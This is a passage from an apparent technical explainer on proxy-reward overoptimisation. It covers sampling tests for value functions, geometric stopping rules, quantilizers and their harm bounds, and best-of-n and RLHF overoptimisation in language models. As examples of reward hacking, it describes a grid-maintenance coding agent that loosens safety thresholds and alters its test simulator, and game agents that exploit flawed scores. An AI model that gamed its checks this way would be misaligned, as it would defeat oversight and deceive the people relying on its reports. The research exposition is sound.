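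The second test applies to a continuous world, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Value functions are continuous, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. The researchers guarantee that, for a randomly sampled state, the probability that the human and agent values differ by more than α is less than β. Cross and colleagues prove that for any human values, and however small α and β are, some catastrophic value function passes this test. They construct one by adding a spike at a state that people value least, so that the agent values it most, and making a few other adjustments. The spike can be so narrow that random sampling almost never finds it.

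In the third setting, human value depends on a list of attributes and rises with each one. The agent cares about the same attributes but may weigh them differently. For example, a restaurant agent with a fixed budget cares about the number of meals served and about customer satisfaction. Whatever its weights, it will end up on the Pareto frontier, where neither attribute can improve unless the other gets worse. At one end of the frontier, the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and gives up on satisfaction entirely. If the attainable combinations are bounded, an agent can pass and still end at a human value of η or less exactly when some point on the frontier has a value that low. The worst possible outcome lies on the frontier only if the set of attainable combinations has an unusual shape.

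### Existence and likelihood

All three results concern whether a catastrophic value function can pass the test. Cross and colleagues stress that the results don't show how likely training is to produce one. They describe the function with the spike as not particularly natural, and expect that most natural functions that pass a strict test would suit people well.

To estimate the probability of catastrophe, we would need to know how likely training is to produce each value function. The obvious assumption, that simpler functions are more likely, doesn't settle the estimate, because how simple a function is depends on the language we describe it in (formally, on the choice of a universal Turing machine), and this choice can make the probability of catastrophe as high or as low as we like.

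A stronger test would solve the problem by requiring the two values to differ by at most ε at every state. An agent that maximises its own values would then choose a state at most 2ε worse for people than the best one, because it can overrate the state it chooses by at most ε and underrate the best state by at most ε. In *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal account of the same research, the researchers accept that a condition of this kind filters out the most severe cases. They doubt that anyone could guarantee it, because a change in one tiny region is enough to break it.

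The theorems also describe what happens as pressure grows without limit, and an agent with catastrophic values may be useful at lower pressure. The agent at the junction does better than no agent up to about k = 25. The results are therefore an argument against unlimited optimisation, but they don't show how well limited optimisation would work. Cross and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and recommend research into designs such as quantilizers.

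### How much the designers would have to say

Marklund and colleagues ask how much information about the designers' preferences a safe objective would need. They compare the agent with two baselines. The first is the best policy chosen in complete ignorance of both the world and the preferences. For example, a humanoid robot running an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is a very capable agent that maximises a reward unrelated to what anyone wants. It might change the world beyond recognition, which is likely to be far worse.

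The junction has rough counterparts to both baselines. The average value is 0.66 without an agent. It would be 0.5 with an agent that maximised randomly chosen values, because that agent would end up at each setting equally often. Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V, which they set between their two baselines. This condition is weaker than the one in Cross and colleagues' theorems, where the outcome has to be the worst possible.

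Their bound, for a maximiser that performs at least as well as V, is

bits of information about the preferences ≥ D ÷ a

A capable agent trying to produce a particular outcome has some probability of succeeding, averaged over the worlds it might find itself in. The number a is this probability for the outcome where it is highest. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins. One lands heads with probability V, and the other with a probability slightly above the second baseline (the average reward there plus half its standard deviation). D grows roughly in line with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. We have to divide by a because the chosen outcome may be unattainable, so the designers need to supply a long list of alternatives.

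At the junction, the agent can produce any setting, so no alternatives are needed, and the designers can name the best setting with 2 bits. Marklund and colleagues have harder cases in mind, such as a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its designers reward it for few outages and for passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It also alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The designers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them, but they can't list every trick in advance.

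An outcome in this example is a complete record of future requests, data and logs. Marklund and colleagues estimate that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designers might need to specify millions or billions. They don't expect an agent's ability to generalise to help much, because similar outcomes will often be unattainable for the same reasons.

The estimate of terabytes seems too high, because the designers only have to specify enough to end up somewhere in the safe set, not a complete record. If one outcome in a billion is safe, picking out a safe one takes about 30 bits. With V at 0.5, the second coin's probability at one in a billion and a at one in a million, the bound is about 14 million bits, or less than 2 megabytes. This is only a lower bound, so the true requirement could be much larger. But the theorem implies an impossible requirement only if safe outcomes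 are extraordinarily rare, or if particular outcomes are far harder to attain than in this example.

### Goldilocks' Law

If the designers can't supply enough information, they can limit the pressure instead. Marklund and colleagues' Goldilocks' Law guarantees that this can work, and its proof shows how strong the guarantee is. The agent starts from an even mixture of the policies that look best given no information, and λ sets the pressure as it did in the workshop.

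The proof constructs a proxy by multiplying the true reward by a small number s and adding random noise that is independent of it. A small enough s makes the information in the proxy as small as we like. Marklund and colleagues then calculate how fast the expected true reward changes when λ starts to rise from 0:

initial rate of change = s × (average variance of the true reward across the starting policies)

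This is the same covariance as at the junction. Independent noise cancels out on average, leaving only the true reward's covariance with itself, which is its variance. The variance is positive as long as some of the starting policies may turn out better than others, which is the law's main condition. The law also assumes finite numbers of policies and outcomes. The expected true reward therefore rises at first as λ increases from 0, so some λ above 0 does better than the starting mixture.

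The law guarantees that some helpful proxy exists, but the designers may not have that one. The railway agent's error makes the worst setting look like the best, so it isn't independent noise. If all four settings start out equally likely, no amount of pressure helps.

The proof also covers only the initial increase in λ, so it doesn't show where the peak is or how high. The less information the proxy contains, the smaller s is and the slower the initial improvement. To find the peak, the designers would have to measure the true reward while raising λ, and overshooting the peak could cause the catastrophe they wanted to avoid. The improvement is an average over possible worlds and preferences, so the agent may still do worse than the starting mixture in the actual world with the actual preferences.

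### Walking into walls

In 2023, Karwowski and colleagues gave a geometric explanation of why true reward first rises and then falls. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a polytope, a shape with flat sides and sharp corners, usually with many more than three dimensions. Expected reward changes at a constant rate along any straight line through this shape, so each reward function corresponds to a direction. The angle between two directions measures how much the two rewards disagree.

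At the junction there is only one decision, so the coordinates are the probabilities of the four settings. The angle between the agent's direction and ours is 97°, which is more than a right angle, so if the agent starts from equal probabilities and moves in its own direction, even its first step takes it away from what we want.

To get a rise followed by a fall from the same starting point, suppose the agent values the crash at 0.91 instead of 1.0. The angle is now 89°. If the agent always moves in the direction that raises its own score fastest, its path has three straight legs:

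| Leg | Where the leg ends | Average value to people at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Start | All settings have a probability of 25% | 0.500 |
| 1 | "Only train 1 turns" reaches zero | 0.504 |
| 2 | "Only train 2 turns" reaches zero | 0.439 |
| 3 | "Both trains go straight on" reaches zero | 0.000 |

Each leg ends at a wall, because probabilities can't fall below zero. The agent then turns and slides along the wall in whichever direction still raises its score fastest. The first leg always helps us if the start is inside the shape and the angle is below 90°. Later legs may not, and here the second leg leads away from what we want. A smaller angle makes a harmful turn less likely, but more pressure makes one more likely, because the agent reaches more walls and, as Karwowski and colleagues prove, gains less and less of its own reward per unit of distance.

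Their experiments varied the pressure in two ways. In one, the agent received a bonus for choosing its actions unpredictably. In the other, it chose each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/α), where Q is the best total reward it could still expect after that action. In both, a large α makes the agent choose almost evenly among its actions, so their base distribution is closer to that of the junction with four equally likely settings than to that of the junction where crashes are rare.

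The simulated worlds included grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff that the agent could slip off, branching trees and random worlds with up to 512 states. For each true reward, Karwowski and colleagues created ten proxies by mixing it in different proportions with a second, randomly drawn reward. The finding that drops occurred in 19.3% of experiments is based on 30,400 data points. Drops were less severe for agents that gave little weight to future rewards.

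### Stopping at the right wall

The geometry also gives a stopping rule. Suppose we know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ (theta), which is less than 90°. We should stop as soon as the next step would satisfy

gain in proxy reward ÷ distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy's direction

If the path makes an angle φ (phi) with the proxy's direction, the true reward could make an angle of up to φ + θ with the path. Once that sum exceeds 90°, the next step might lower the true reward, so the rule stops the agent at exactly that point. If the proxy gain per unit of distance keeps falling, the stopping point is where the lowest possible true reward is highest along the path.

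For the agent that values the crash at 0.91, the gains per unit of distance on the three legs are 1, 0.41 and 0.02 times the length of the proxy's direction. The sine of 89° is 0.9998, so the rule allows the first leg and stops the agent before the second. This is the best point on the path, though at 0.504 the agent has achieved very little.

Karwowski and colleagues applied the rule to the same simulated worlds, and it prevented the drop in every case. But it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. The rule stops when any reward within the angle θ would start to fall, even though most of them would still be rising. The losses were smaller when θ was small. Following the path exactly would take too much computation, because the number of corners grows exponentially with the number of states. The experiments instead approximated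 it using the two ways of varying the pressure.

The guarantee depends on the angle θ. If the designers believed the angle was at most 20° when it was 89°, the rule would let the agent finish the second leg, and the average value to people would fall to 0.439, below where it started. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of training data, or by asking experts to judge the true reward directly. At the junction, experts who checked the three safe settings but not the crash would find that the agent agreed with them perfectly. They would estimate the angle as zero, and the rule would then let the agent continue until the trains crashed.

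## The quantilizer

At the railway junction, the stopping rule failed when the experts never checked the crash. Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed a limit that doesn't depend on checking every setting. It restricts how much more often an agent takes any action than somebody the designers already trust would take it. She called an agent that follows this rule a quantilizer. The designers supply a score, a fraction q and a base distribution, such as the probability that a human operator would take each action. The agent then does the following:

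1. It ranks all actions by expected score.
2. It goes down the ranking from the top, adding up base probabilities until the total reaches q.
3. It divides the base probability of each action in this top group by q, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. If only part of the last action's probability fits into the group, only that part counts.
4. It draws one action at random according to the new probabilities.

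With q = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser restricted to actions that have nonzero probability under the base distribution.

At the junction, each safe setting had a base probability of 0.33 and the crash had 0.01, but the agent wrongly valued the crash most. If q is 0.1, the top group contains the crash's 0.01 and 0.09 from "both trains go straight on". Dividing these by 0.1 gives a 10% chance of a crash and a 90% chance that both trains go straight on.

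| q | Both trains go straight on | Only train 2 turns | Only train 1 turns | Crash | Average value to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1% | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 66% | 32% | 0% | 2% | 0.82 |
| 0.34 | 97% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.00 |

The best row is better than the Boltzmann optimiser's best result, an average of 0.82 with a 6% chance of a crash. In the last row, the top group contains only the crash, so the trains crash every time. A quantilizer therefore protects against a disaster only if q is much larger than the disaster's base probability.

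### The bound and its proof

Let p(a) be the base probability of an action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. Step 3 guarantees that

Q(a) ≤ p(a) ÷ q

Actions entirely within the top group get probability p(a) ÷ q. The action at the edge gets at most p(a) ÷ q, and all others get zero, so the density ratio never exceeds 1/q.

The limit on costs follows in one line. If c(a) is any cost that is never negative, then

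Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ Σ (p(a) ÷ q) × c(a) = (1/q) × (expected cost under the base distribution)

*New paper*, MIRI's announcement of Taylor's work, gives this bound as 10 times the base distribution's expected cost for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. If we set the cost to 1 for disastrous actions and 0 for the rest, the expected cost is the probability of disaster. A disaster with a base probability of one in a million then has a probability of at most one in 10,000 when q is 0.01. The designers don't have to know which actions are disastrous or how highly the agent rates them. But one in 10,000 may still be too high, since a company that runs 10,000 such agents once a day could expect up to one disaster a day.

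The bound holds only if the cost is never negative. The proof replaces each probability with a larger one, which would lower the total wherever the cost was negative. The bound therefore doesn't cover the loss if a quantilizer stops doing something that had a hidden benefit.

An agent can also quantilize without listing every action. It could draw 1,000 actions from the base distribution, score them and pick one of the best ten at random. An action a appears 1,000 × p(a) times on average, and each appearance has at most a 1 in 10 chance of being picked, so the agent picks a with probability at most 100 × p(a). By the same argument, an agent that takes the best of n random draws makes no action more than n times as probable as it is under the base distribution. For a q of one in a billion, the agent would have to score at least a billion draws.

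### The best choice against an unknown cost

Quantilizing is also optimal, in a certain sense, against an adversary who sees the agent's probabilities and then chooses the cost of every action. The only restriction is that the expected cost under the base distribution may not exceed some number k.

The adversary will put the entire cost on the action whose probability has risen by the largest factor. In the workshop example, training made the film over the lens 50 times as probable, raising it from 0.001 to 0.05. An adversary with k = 0.01 would give the film a cost of 10 and everything else a cost of 0. The expected cost is then 0.01 under the base distribution and 0.5 under the trained robot's distribution. In general, the worst-case expected cost is k times the largest density ratio.

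Suppose the designers accept a worst-case cost of k/q, which means that no density ratio may exceed 1/q. To get the highest expected score within this limit, the agent should give the best action as much probability as the limit allows, then the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. A quantilizer does this, so no agent with the same worst-case cost has a higher expected score.

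If an agent takes an action with a base probability of zero, there is no limit to the harm it could cause in the worst case. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that this affects some common designs, such as agents that combine imitation with optimisation by choosing the action with the highest weighted sum of score and similarity to human demonstrations. Where actions vary continuously, like the angle of a robot's arm, each exact action has a base probability of zero, so an agent that settles on a single one has no guaranteed limit on harm.

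Real errors in a proxy may be less harmful than the ones this adversary would choose, in which case the quantilizer is more cautious than it needs to be. A reader of a later proposal remarked that almost any way of restraining an optimiser is optimal against some adversary. The designers therefore have to ask which adversary fits their own uncertainty about the proxy's errors. At the junction, the worst case actually happens, because the agent is wrong only about its top-ranked setting.

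### Whatever the agent builds

The quantilizer is a precise version of the limit on choices suggested earlier for thermostats. Using it doesn't require deciding which of the things the agent builds are optimisers, because building a film motor or switching on another AI counts as an action like any other.

The same reasoning applies to a satisficer's tendency to hand its task to a maximiser. MIRI notes that maximising can be a good way to satisfice but isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. If such delegation is very rare in the base distribution, a quantilizer will seldom do it. Whether a quantilizer would keep its own decision rule if it could rewrite itself is a separate question.

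Small maximising steps inside the agent don't break the bound. The agent can sort lists, pick the most relevant memory and search thoroughly for good plans while it works out the ranking, because only the final draw has to follow the rule. This avoids having to find every maximising step in a trained network, but it assumes that the agent's thinking affects the world only through the action it draws. If the agent sends messages or runs programs while it is still working out the ranking, the bound doesn't apply to those actions.

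### A safe and known base distribution

The bound is relative to the base distribution, so it offers little reassurance if that distribution is risky. If painters cause a disaster in one job out of 1,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may cause a disaster in one job out of 10.

The choice of base distribution matters more than the randomness. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends proofs that optimal agents tend to seek power to many other decision procedures, so it is not obvious that picking at random among good plans is a protection in itself. If every possible plan had the same base probability, the top 1% might consist largely of plans for acquiring resources. Most of these plans are very rare when the base distribution is human behaviour.

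The designers also have to know the base distribution, and they usually have only a sample of it. A few thousand demonstrations are too few to tell whether an action has a probability of one in 10,000 or one in a million. Suppose painters do something harmful once in a million jobs, but a network trained to imitate them gives it a probability of one in 10,000. A quantilizer that uses the network with q = 0.01 may do it in 1% of jobs, which is 10,000 times as often as the painters.

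A human base distribution also limits how useful the agent can be. With q = 0.01, the agent does about as well as somebody picking at random from the top 1% of human attempts. If a human would find a working design only once in a billion attempts, the agent needs a q of about one in a billion to find it reliably. The bound then allows any disaster to be up to a billion times more likely than under the base distribution, and nobody can check that a disaster's base probability is far below one in a billion.

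### Ten choices in a row

If an agent quantilizes each choice separately, the density ratios multiply, as they did for the 30-step planner. With q = 0.01, the limit on the combined ratio for ten choices is 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰. A plan that painters would carry out once in 10²² attempts could then happen 1% of the time.

This is harmless if the cost of the sequence is just the sum of the costs of its steps. The expected cost of each step rises at most 100-fold, so the expected total does too, however many steps there are. But costs don't always add up this way. Taylor gives the example of a trading program that either buys or sells one share every minute, with a base probability of one half for each. Another computer records the trades as ones and zeros, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as a program. If the trades spell out a dangerous AI, running the file is a catastrophe,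 even though quantilizing at most doubled the probability of each trade. Taylor doesn't expect quantilizing each trade separately to produce this sequence, but the example shows that adding up the costs of single trades can miss nearly all of the danger.

The agent could instead quantilize once, over complete plans or policies. The limit is then 1/q for the whole sequence, however the steps combine. The agent can still sample the plan one step at a time, as long as the probabilities at each step take the earlier steps into account.

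But the gains shrink as plans get longer. Suppose each choice earns a score between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely under the base distribution, and the agent tries to raise the total. The following averages are for q = 0.01:

| Number of choices | Average score per choice, quantilizing each choice | Average score per choice, quantilizing the whole plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
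| 10 | 0.995 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.58 |
| 10,000 | 0.995 | 0.51 |

A random plan averages 0.50. Good and bad luck mostly cancel out over 10,000 choices, so even the best 1% of random plans are barely better than the rest.

### Counting time spent in each state

In 2018, Vanessa Kosoy worked out an intermediate approach for Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states by taking actions. She assumes that the unknown cost is a penalty attached to each state, which the agent pays for as long as it is there. What matters is then the share of time the agent spends in each state, with later times counting for less, and the exact sequence of actions no longer matters. Her agent chooses the policy that maximises

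(average reward) − η × (largest ratio, over all states, of the agent's share of time to the reference policy's)

The reference policy serves as the base distribution, and η (eta) is the largest average penalty that policy could be incurring without the designers' knowledge.

In the workshop example, the state is the condition in which the latest job left the car and the camera. The painters leave film over the lens 0.1% of the time, and the camera then overstates the share of pink by 1.00, so η is 0.001. A robot that always covers the lens has a reward of 1.00 and a ratio of 1,000, so its score is 1.00 − 1,000 × 0.001 = 0. A robot that always applies two coats has a reward of 0.97 and a ratio of about 10, so its score is about 0.97 − 10 × 0.001 = 0.96. Applying two coats therefore scores higher, although the calculation uses no information about which state carries the penalty.

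Kosoy proves that if rewards are discounted by a fixed fraction at each step, some optimal policy depends only on the current state, though it may have to choose actions at random. An algorithm can compute this policy in polynomial time, so quantilizing in this setting is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

The designers must know how actions lead from one state to another, and the penalty must depend only on states. In the trading example, the penalty depends on the recorded file. If the description of the state includes the file, an algorithm that has to consider every possible file will never finish, because there are 2 to the power of a million of them. Leaving the file out avoids this problem, but then the guarantee doesn't cover the catastrophe.

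### A maximiser with short instructions

In "Quantilizer ≡ Optimizer with a Bounded Amount of Output", a 2021 post listed in GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* index, the user itaibn0 objected that a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ scores about as well as a perfect maximiser limited to strategies n bits long, give or take a fixed number of bits. People at MIRI were already dissatisfied with the idea of making AI safe by restricting its outputs, so itaibn0 considered quantilizers a failure too.

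There are only about 2ⁿ strategies of n bits, so a base distribution that favours short strategies gives each of them a probability of at least roughly 2⁻ⁿ. This includes the strategy the maximiser would choose, which is therefore common enough to fill the quantilizer's top group unless better strategies fill it. Either way, the quantilizer scores at least as well as the maximiser.

The second half uses a fixed, numbered list of strategies that a pseudo-random number generator draws from the base distribution. About one in 2ⁿ of them belongs to the quantilizer's top group, so the first member of that group on the list probably has a number not much greater than 2ⁿ. Writing down that number takes about n bits, so a maximiser with slightly more than n bits of output can name the strategy and do about as well as the quantilizer.

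Equal performance here means an equal score, and the score leaves out the harm the designers worry about. Suppose a dangerous program fits into 20 bits and has the highest score, but painters would run it only once in 10¹⁵ jobs. A maximiser with 20 bits of output runs it every time. A quantilizer with q = 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, runs it at most about once in a billion jobs.

The first half of the argument avoids this case by assuming that all short strategies are reasonably common under the base distribution. On that assumption, the maximiser, like the quantilizer, can't make its chosen strategy more than about 2ⁿ times as probable, so the two agents have almost the same bound on harm. But this would be a poor base distribution, because it makes every short dangerous program fairly common. In the second half, the maximiser picks the best of 2ⁿ random draws from the base distribution,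 which also makes no strategy more than 2ⁿ times as probable. The two agents are therefore about equally dangerous when both have to draw on the same base distribution. The maximiser can be far more dangerous when it may write any short instruction, so the protection comes almost entirely from the base distribution rather than from the small number of bits.

A small exact calculation in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) supports this. It compares flexible optimisation with a bounded family of adjustments, starting from a base distribution with an average true reward of 0.31. With one proxy, flexible optimisation raised the true reward to 0.67, but the reward then fell to 0.40. The bounded family ended at 0.60. The second proxy had a severe error that was easy to reach from the base distribution. With this proxy, optimisation within the bounded family led to a policy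 with a proxy reward of 0.87 and a true reward of only 0.04.

### When imitation or maximising is better

Carey examined when a quantilizer has the best guarantee. In his model, true performance is the explicit reward that the agent can see plus a hidden part that it can't. The demonstrators lose at most k on average through the hidden part. Which strategy does best in the worst case depends on how good or bad the hidden part can be:

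| Possible values of the hidden part | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| Never above 0, with no lower limit | Quantilizing | The quantilizer's average explicit reward minus k/q |
| Never below −c, with no upper limit | Imitating or maximising, whichever guarantees more | The demonstrators' average explicit reward minus k, or the highest explicit reward minus c |
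| No limit in either direction | Imitating | The demonstrators' average explicit reward minus k |

The first row also covers hidden benefits with a known ceiling, but with a weaker guarantee. Even in this row, if better explicit rewards are too rare to be worth the extra risk, q may have to be 1, which is imitation.

In the second row, a maximiser loses at most c, so if c is small it may as well take the action with the highest explicit reward. The highest camera score in the workshop is 1.00. If the camera could never overstate the share of pink by more than 0.05, a maximiser would be guaranteed 0.95, which is more than the 0.906 guaranteed by imitating the painters. If the camera could overstate it by up to 0.2, the maximiser would be guaranteed only 0.80, and imitation would be better.

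The third row matters for powerful agents because their actions might do enormous good as well as enormous harm. Suppose people take two ordinary actions equally often, one with a hidden benefit of a million and the other with a hidden harm of a million. The average is zero, so the demonstrators appear safe. An agent that instead takes the harmful action 51% of the time has an expected loss of 20,000. MIRI lists this as a known weakness of the quantilizer, which behaves poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value.

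Carey also tested the idea on three simulated tasks, each with a misleading explicit reward. In Mountain Car, the reward was how far right the car was, and an agent trained on it stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish. In Hopper, a one-legged robot was rewarded for leaning forward at the ankle, so it did that and fell over. In Video Pinball, the explicit reward was the game's own score, and the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, which the true score penalised. The quantilizers were networks trained to imitate only the best-scoring fraction of the human demonstrations.

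The quantilizers did better than the maximising agents on all three tasks, but they beat plain imitation only in Hopper. There, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than imitation, while larger values of q brought little improvement. In the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of these was Video Pinball, the only task where the guarantee applies and the one where the theory predicted the best results. The abstract is more favourable, reporting that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks".

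Small samples may explain part of this. Carey had 3,835 demonstrations for Hopper, 901 for Mountain Car and 380 for Video Pinball, so the top 1% contained about 38, 9 and 4 of them. The networks also only approximated the distribution the theorem covers. In Hopper, the software averaged the network's predicted movements for each joint instead of drawing one at random, and the average of two human movements may be one that no human made. The success in Hopper is therefore evidence that imitating the best demonstrations can work, but it doesn't test the bound.

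### Setting q by testing the proxy

The designers can also use the guarantee in the first row of Carey's table to choose q. At the junction, the agent overrates the crash by 1.0, and the crash has a base probability of 1%, so the agent's average error is 0.01. For each q, the designers can subtract 0.01/q from the quantilizer's average score. The result is highest at q = 0.34, which was also the best row in the table of outcomes. They would have chosen this q without knowing that the crash was the setting with the wrong value.

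They can estimate the average error by drawing settings at random from the base distribution and asking experts to judge them. If no error can exceed 1.0 and 300 draws contain no errors, they can be about 95% confident that the average error is at most 0.01. At the junction, 300 draws would almost certainly include a crash, so the experts would notice the problem.

This makes the sampling test somewhat useful for quantilizers, though Cross and colleagues found it inadequate for unlimited optimisers. The test allows a random state's score to differ from its true value by more than α only with a probability below β. If the random states come from the base distribution and all values lie between 0 and 1, the average error is at most α + β, so a quantilizer's true performance falls short of its score by at most (α + β)/q. With α and β both at 0.001 and q at 0.05, the shortfall is at most 0.04.

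In 2023, Jeremy Gillen proposed a more general method for setting the limit from the proxy's reliability. His proxy gives a probability distribution over each policy's value, so its uncertainty can differ between policies. The designers measure how improbable the true values were according to the proxy, averaged over policies from the base distribution, and work out an upper bound on this average. Adding a constant keeps the measure from being negative, which makes it a cost, so the 1/q bound applies to it. The agent then considers every value function the bound allows and chooses the distribution over policies with the highest worst-case expected value.

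In Gillen's toy examples, the answer was often an ordinary quantilizer. Sometimes, unlike a quantilizer with a fixed q, the agent also avoided the very top of the ranking because the proxy's estimates were too uncertain there.

Gillen invented the reliability bound in these examples and deliberately set it at more than ten times the actual error, because theoretical bounds for neural networks tend to be loose. He cites one that guaranteed an error rate of at most about 16% for a network that reads handwritten digits, when the network's estimated error rate was 1.8%. If a bound on the average cost is nine times too high, q has to be nine times larger for the same guarantee, which makes the agent much less useful. Testing on fresh examples gives tighter bounds, but only for situations like those in the test. Gillen also concedes that developers will be tempted to bypass a limit that makes their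 system less capable.

### Recent relatives

GreaterWrong describes the quantilizer as "more of a theoretical tool" than a design someone could build. In a discussion published by the research organisation Forethought, someone who helped develop a proposal for risk-averse AI says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. Researchers have nevertheless developed methods that approximate a quantilizer in language models and robots.

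*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) trains language models on the rank of an answer instead of its raw reward. The rank is the share of the original model's answers that score lower. A setting β controls how strongly training favours high ranks. At β = 0.1, only the top 23% of answers become more probable. At 0.01 it is the top 5%, and at 0.001 the top 1%. If training reached its exact optimum, the probability of an answer with rank r would be proportional to its original probability times e^(r/β). Since ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the original model, no answer could become more than about 1/β times as probable, which is close to Taylor's bound. A β of 0.01 would give the same 100-fold limit as a quantilizer with q = 0.01, although the method favours the highest-ranked answers instead of treating the whole top group alike. A trained network only approximates the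 optimum, so the limit isn't guaranteed.

Other methods leave the model unchanged and select among its answers. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies using a proxy reward to choose among several answers, where the true reward can rise and then fall, as it did in the workshop. One of its methods draws a random number of answers, μ + 1 on average, and takes the one with the highest proxy reward. By the same argument as for the best of n draws, no answer becomes more than μ + 1 times as probable as it is under the model alone.

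*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies selection to robots controlled by a model that takes in images and instructions. As the number of candidate actions grew, the robot increasingly chose actions whose predicted scores were too high. The researchers therefore also tested a softer rule on 75 candidates, which spreads the choice over several high-scoring actions instead of always taking the best. Under either rule, an action is at most 75 times as probable in a single choice as it is under the model alone. But a robot makes many choices during a task, and these limits multiply, so the limit for a sequence of ten choices is above 10¹⁸.

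## Language models optimised against a learned reward

Developers of language models also select among candidates with a learned score. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and a network called a reward model learns to predict their choices. Its score is a proxy for people's judgement. Developers can optimise the score by picking the highest-scoring of several responses, or by reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

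A language model is a base distribution, and software can calculate the probability it gives to any response, whereas in the workshop example nobody knew exactly how often painters do something unusual. Optimisation is therefore easiest to measure in language models, and most experiments on bounding it use them.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the unchanged model and returns the one with the highest score.

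We can calculate the KL divergence from the base model without knowing anything about the responses. Let the rank u of a response be the share of the base model's responses that score lower. The ranks of random responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and all n of them fall below u with probability uⁿ. Best-of-n therefore makes a response of rank u about n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as probable as before. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the winning responses gives

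KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The second step works because ln u averages −1/n for the highest of n evenly spread ranks. For n = 1,000, the result is about 5.9 nats, or 8.5 bits. (A nat is the unit we get with natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits.)

The other two measures give different numbers for the same procedure:

| n | KL divergence | Largest density ratio, as a logarithm | Average rank count of the winner |
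|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 bits | 3.3 bits | 4.2 bits |
| 100 | 5.2 bits | 6.6 bits | 7.5 bits |
| 1,000 | 8.5 bits | 10.0 bits | 10.8 bits |

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the KL formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. The formula is exact in the limit where each response has negligible probability, so the n draws never repeat, and no two responses have the same score. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Best-of-n can at most make the better one certain, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69 nats), while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

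The formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. For a long essay, δ might be below one in a billion, so the error for n = 1,000 would be at most 0.002 nats. For a one-word answer, the formula can be far too high. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) restates the upper bound. Beirami and colleagues credit this later paper with extending the bound to continuous outputs, such as images.

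### Gold scores and proxy scores

The standard experiment on overoptimisation comes from OpenAI and used models of the GPT-3 generation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted to know how people's judgement of responses changes as optimisation pressure on the proxy rises. Asking people at every level of pressure would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead, which they called the gold model. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with it and trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of them. They then optimised responses against each proxy and recorded the gold model's score.

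The gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the results:

- best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

The numbers a and b depend on the proxy and the method. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, where the KL divergence is about 10 nats.

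Larger proxies had a smaller b for best-of-n, so gold scores fell later. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 they were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation because its responses were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may always have been better in the training data, so the proxy continues to reward length when answers are already too long. Random noise in the proxy doesn't explain the fall. If the gold score and the proxy's error are independent and both follow a bell curve, selecting for a high proxy score also selects for error, but the gold score still rises. With equal variances, it rises by half a point on average for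 each extra point of proxy score.

These results are now dated in one respect, as Gao and colleagues predicted. They wrote that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for models that could. The experiment also leaves out any difference between what the gold model scores highly and what people want.

### The same KL, different pressure

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning gave different gold scores at the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL to reach its peak gold score and to overoptimise. With best-of-n, KL grows roughly with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step changes the model from the previous step, and without a penalty KL grew approximately with the square of the number of steps. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked more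 alike, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold score.

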